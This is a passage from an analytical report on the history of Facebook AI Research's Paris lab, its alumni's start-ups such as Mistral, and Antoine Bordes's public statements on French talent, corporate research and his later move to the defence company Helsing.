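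Later complaints were about FAIR's purpose. Former employees told Fortune that the lab had been "dying a slow death" while Meta favoured teams with commercial goals. LeCun said much the same in 2026 at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, saying that Zuckerberg had created a unit called TBD Lab in 2025 to connect FAIR with the Llama organisation, and that FAIR was drawn into its short-term goals. French Tech Journal reported that talk of restricting publications was another reason for LeCun's departure. LeCun said he was not bitter, but he had a rival company to promote by then.

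Separate reporting gives some support to the complaint about publishing. According to heise online, which cited The Information, FAIR's researchers had to go through additional reviews before they could publish, and some considered this an attack on their freedom. Extra reviews are much milder than a ban, but they weakened the freedom to publish that LeCun had relied on to attract good scientists.

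Bordes, who cited the war in Ukraine, had left before most of these changes.

### Other explanations for the start-ups

Selective schooling may have helped the lab's alumni succeed, but it can't fully explain their success. FAIR Paris recruited from a small group of people, and Lample and Mensch had both studied at the École polytechnique, one of France's most selective schools. If such schools produce both good researchers and ambitious founders, many of the alumni might have done well without the lab. But a mathematics degree doesn't teach anyone to train a model on 2,048 processors, and these schools had been producing able mathematicians for generations before the lab opened.

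Researchers could learn that at DeepMind as well, and DeepMind has a good claim to part of the credit for Mistral. Mensch, one of Mistral's three founders, came from there and had co-authored the 2022 result on model size from which the LLaMA team started. Mistral brought together researchers from two foreign-owned labs who had worked on the same problem, so its founding is better evidence for the value of having several such labs than for that of FAIR Paris in particular. DeepMind also competed with the start-ups for FAIR Paris alumni, and had hired six of them for its Paris office by April 2025.

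Mistral's founders needed money as well as skill, because training large models is so expensive. The company's investors include the American firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed, the chipmaker Nvidia, and now Samsung. Before the boom in generative AI, researchers with the same experience would have found it much harder to raise as much money, which helps explain why Mistral appeared in 2023, eight years after the Paris lab opened. Experience at FAIR may still have mattered to investors, who could see from the LLaMA paper what two of the founders had achieved.

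Public money has helped too. Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, is a shareholder in Mistral. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* that the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund was one of the lead investors in the 2026 round. That round came three years after the company's launch, so it helps explain Mistral's growth but not its founding. The state probably contributed more to the founding by paying for much of the education of the people involved and subsidising the CIFRE theses that brought Lample and others to the lab.

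## What Bordes has said about French talent and research

Few of Bordes's public statements are about French talent or the kind of research FAIR Paris did. He made them all while representing Facebook or Helsing, so they are better evidence of the case he made for those companies than of his private views.

### 2018: Facebook's offer to France

On 22 January 2018, the day of the Versailles summit, Bordes gave the Financial Times a statement as director of the Paris lab. Business Insider's *Facebook is planning to spend €10 million expanding its artificial intelligence centre* has the fullest version. Bordes said Facebook had chosen France for its first international AI lab because of the country's excellence in the field. He added, "We believe in France's potential to be a leader in AI", and said the company wanted to contribute resources to speed up research there.

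The "we" in the statement is Facebook. Bordes was probably in New York when the company chose Paris, and he did not yet run the lab. He repeats the explanation Facebook gave in 2015 and leaves out the difficulty of recruiting in London, which LeCun described later.

More researchers, PhD students and servers would increase the amount of AI research done in France. It is less clear that they would help France lead, because that depends on who controls the research and who profits from it. Bordes did not discuss this in his short statement, and Facebook's announcement was no more specific. The company wanted "a key role" in France's ambition to become a champion of AI, according to *Facebook to train 65,000 in French job schemes* (2018), an AFP report.

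Facebook had its own reasons to please the French government. On the same day, it promised free training in digital skills to 50,000 jobseekers and 15,000 women who wanted to start companies. Meyer thought the training and the research money could largely be taken at face value, but also saw them as useful lobbying points while European regulators were pursuing Facebook over hate speech, privacy and tax. The lab was also about to double its number of researchers, and praising French science could help it recruit them.

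### PhD training and departures from public labs

Bordes left CNRS for Facebook and then ran a lab with many PhD students, so he was well placed to answer the complaint that American companies were draining French public research. He doesn't seem to have done so in public, and other people made Facebook's case.

The French parliament held a round table on AI research strategy for a report published in March 2017. The contents list from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, shows that Facebook's speaker was Delphine Reyre, its director of public affairs for Europe. Google also sent a public affairs director, whereas the joint Inria-Microsoft research centre sent its director, the scientist Laurent Massoulié.

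The company's fullest defence is its July 2018 post describing researchers who divide their time between FAIR and a university (Facebook, 2018). LeCun, who evidently wrote the post, also argued that PhD students gain from working with FAIR because they meet researchers with a wide range of expertise and can use enough computing power for large experiments. That is a good argument for joint PhDs, since few university labs could offer as much computing power.

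The post is less convincing on the loss of senior researchers in France. It names eight people with positions at both Facebook and universities in the United States, Canada, Britain and Israel, but gives French critics no example of a professor who joined the company and kept teaching in France. The list was only a selection, and Denoyer may have had a similar arrangement at the Sorbonne.

### 2019: research without a product

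In a July 2019 interview with the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, Bordes, then Facebook's director of AI research, argued that companies miss opportunities if they pay only for research directly related to their products. He gave the example of robotics, saying that Facebook had no business in the field and could not know whether it would ever want one, but if it did, it would already have people who understood the subject and could enter the market early. Calcalist paraphrased most of the interview, so his exact wording is uncertain.

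In Bordes' argument, research is insurance against being wrong about the future. A company spends modestly on several subjects, expecting many of them never to matter to its business. One success can pay for the rest if expertise takes years to build and latecomers cannot catch up. One objection is that a rich company can wait and buy a start-up that already has the expertise, as Meta did with WaveForms in 2025. Bordes' argument is therefore strongest where experts are scarce and expensive, as they were in AI.

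Bordes also described work much closer to Facebook's business than robotics. He wanted software to do 99% of its learning without examples that people had labelled. In one exercise, a program has to restore the colours to a black-and-white copy of a photograph. To do this well it must learn to tell sky from sand, and it can check its answer against the original, so nobody has to label anything. After enough practice, Bordes said, a program might learn to recognise cats from about a dozen labelled photographs instead of tens of thousands. This research had no particular product, but it was easy to justify commercially because a company that sorts billions of photographs could use such a method almost everywhere. Robotics is a better test of his argument because it is harder to justify in this way.

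Bordes also defended research for its possible benefit to people outside Facebook. Speaking about one project (the article doesn't make clear which), he said that nobody needed to know what it was for. The research and code were public, so a start-up might use them one day.

Later events support him on that point. Pinecone and Zilliz both built products with FAISS, which the lab had released two years before the interview. Bordes also described a test of whether machines understand "intuitive physics", such as that a dropped bottle falls. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is now working on a closely related problem. The start-up has benefited mainly through people and ideas, and it is too early to say whether it will succeed.

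A benefit to start-ups gives Facebook's shareholders little reason to pay for the research. Openness did help the company recruit, but managers can easily decide that this gain is too small or too slow. Research without a product then has no revenue to justify it, so it lasts only as long as the parent company's leaders believe in it.

Meta's job cuts of October 2025 show how quickly such support can weaken. Alexandr Wang, the company's new head of AI, wrote in a memo quoted by Fortune (2025) that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". According to R&D World, just under 3,000 people remained in the division, so Meta had cut about one in six jobs there. FAIR had already been competing with product teams for computing power before the cuts.

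Meta dismissed people who worked on products and infrastructure as well as researchers, so the cuts don't prove that it singled out research without a product. At least 318 of the roughly 600 jobs were at its Menlo Park headquarters, so most of the cuts can't have been in Paris. But Meta kept hiring for its superintelligence lab, which shows that it prioritized that lab.

Governments cut research budgets too, but a public institute exists to do research and gives many of its scientists permanent posts, like the one Bordes had at CNRS. His 2019 argument is a good reason for a company to pay for some basic research, but not for a country to rely on a company for it.

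### 2023: leaving Meta for Helsing

In March 2023 Bordes told Bloomberg that the war in Ukraine was "a big driver" of his decision to leave Meta and that people should not take the survival of democracies for granted (*Former Meta AI Executive Bordes Joins European Defense Tech Firm*, 2023). In Helsing's press release that month, he called leaving a tough decision and described himself as a believer in Europe's potential "when we all work together towards a common goal". He also said he wanted European democracies to lead in defence technology.

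Neither text contains criticism of Meta. Bordes called building up its AI team a privilege, and did not mention the disputes over computing power that reportedly drove away some of the LLaMA team. People rarely attack a former employer in a new employer's press release, so his silence is weak evidence of whether those disputes affected him. His phrase "a big driver" also allows for other reasons. Prickett (2025) reports in *Intelligent Defense and the AI Revolution*, a post on a data storage company's blog, that Bordes told an audience in Dubai in 2025 that he had seen defence and health care as fields that AI could transform.

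Helsing's managers in France went further than Bordes in presenting the move as a national success. In the French version of the release (Helsing, 2023), Marc Fontaine, president of the French subsidiary, called the appointment proof that France could attract the best people and linked it to French and European sovereignty. The appointment is weak evidence of France's appeal, because Bordes had trained in France and had already run a lab in Paris for an American company. Antoine de Braquilanges, the subsidiary's managing director, said Bordes was part of a wider movement of French engineers taking skills from the technology industry into defence.

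The French release describes Helsing as "French and European", but the company is headquartered in Germany, so a French engineer who joins it is working more for European independence than for French independence. Bordes also shifted from talking about France's potential in 2018 to talking about Europe's in 2023.

### How Helsing competes for engineers

Helsing needs people like those FAIR Paris trained, and it may not be able to outbid American companies for them. Gulf Today's *This is how Europe's defence startups are luring AI talent* (2025), a Reuters report, cites figures from the salary website Glassdoor showing that Helsing paid AI engineers up to $150,000 a year, compared with $270,000 at the American data analytics company Palantir and $380,000 at Google. The comparison is rough because pay in Europe is generally lower, but the pay gap explains why a European defence company would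 appeal to engineers' sense of purpose. Such appeals can also be sincere. Several engineers and executives told Reuters that the war in Ukraine had made defence work more attractive.

The same report cites a count of leading AI engineers in defence by Zeki, a company that tracks AI talent and judges engineers by their published research and similar achievements. Between 2014 and 2024, the number rose from 144 to 1,700 in Europe and from 487 to 6,927 in the United States. Europe's total therefore fell from about 30% of the American total to about 25%.

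In Dubai, Bordes also argued for clear rules that stay the same for five to ten years, which he said would give AI builders confidence. He thought it very hard to adapt regulations to something that changes every month. Helsing, like any company planning long projects, would benefit from such stability. He remembered FAIR as part of an early period of "foundational research", papers and university collaborations, before large companies put AI into their products and other industries took it up.

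### 2026: advice to students at École Polytechnique

In June 2026 Bordes, by then Helsing's chief scientific officer, spoke to first-year students at the École Polytechnique, where Lample and Mensch had studied. The school is also a military academy, so many of its students have to think about working for the state, the armed forces or private companies. École Polytechnique's *The use of AI in the military* (2026) reports that he called his own move from Meta "a huge leap" because military questions had seemed very distant to him. He said he had asked himself what people would do with the technology he developed, and that engineers he now interviews for jobs ask the same question.

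He answered that engineers share responsibility for how their work is used, and that refusing to take part has consequences too. Other powers are developing military AI, he said, and "We cannot depend on countries that do not share our values." He said the decision to open fire must stay with humans, and that engineers can help by designing systems that require several military experts to approve it. But he also told the students that Helsing's engineers "are not the decision-makers". Engineers who join the company can therefore influence how safe its systems are, but they have to trust governments and armies to use them well. That is the main difficulty with his advice for a student worried about ending up, as one of them put it, on the wrong side of history.

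According to the school's article, Bordes argues for developing defence technology in Europe "without relying on third countries", and Helsing gives priority to Europeans in its funding and on its board. Both statements are the school's paraphrase. Bordes' quoted words are narrower. He warned against depending on countries with different values and said Helsing trusted France, Germany, the United Kingdom and their allies, a group that includes the United States.

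A month later Helsing raised $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion. Much of the money came from the American banks JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs and from a Canadian pension fund, according to Dina (2026), in *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation*. The press first reported the deal in May, so Helsing was probably raising the money when Bordes spoke. Helsing has needed a good deal of North American money to grow, although it sells independence to European governments. Giving priority to Europeans doesn't mean excluding everybody else, however, and investors don't necessarily control a company.

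### Did Bordes change his position?

In 2018 Bordes presented an American company's lab as helping France lead in AI. In 2026 he warned students about depending on others. The two positions conflict if leading in AI means controlling the people and computers that produce it. FAIR Paris employed scientists trained at French institutions, but executives in California set its budget and could change its purpose, as they did in 2025. By the standard Bordes applies to defence, the lab was the kind of dependence France should avoid.

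Bordes's positions are consistent if leadership begins with skilled people. FAIR Paris gave researchers experience that was hard to get elsewhere in France, and some of them later took it to European companies, above all Mistral, which is now Helsing's partner in military AI. Bordes was also talking about two different things, research and weapons. A government can welcome foreign money for open research and still want its weapons to come from companies it trusts.

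The second reading fits Bordes' words better, because he never said in 2018 that France should rely on Facebook, or in 2026 that French researchers should avoid American employers. It is less convincing as a defence of the 2018 offer, because Facebook was paying for staff and students to do its own research, and nothing in Bordes' statement suggests that it expected them to build European rivals. France benefited from such rivals only when people left Facebook, and most had not left by April 2025.
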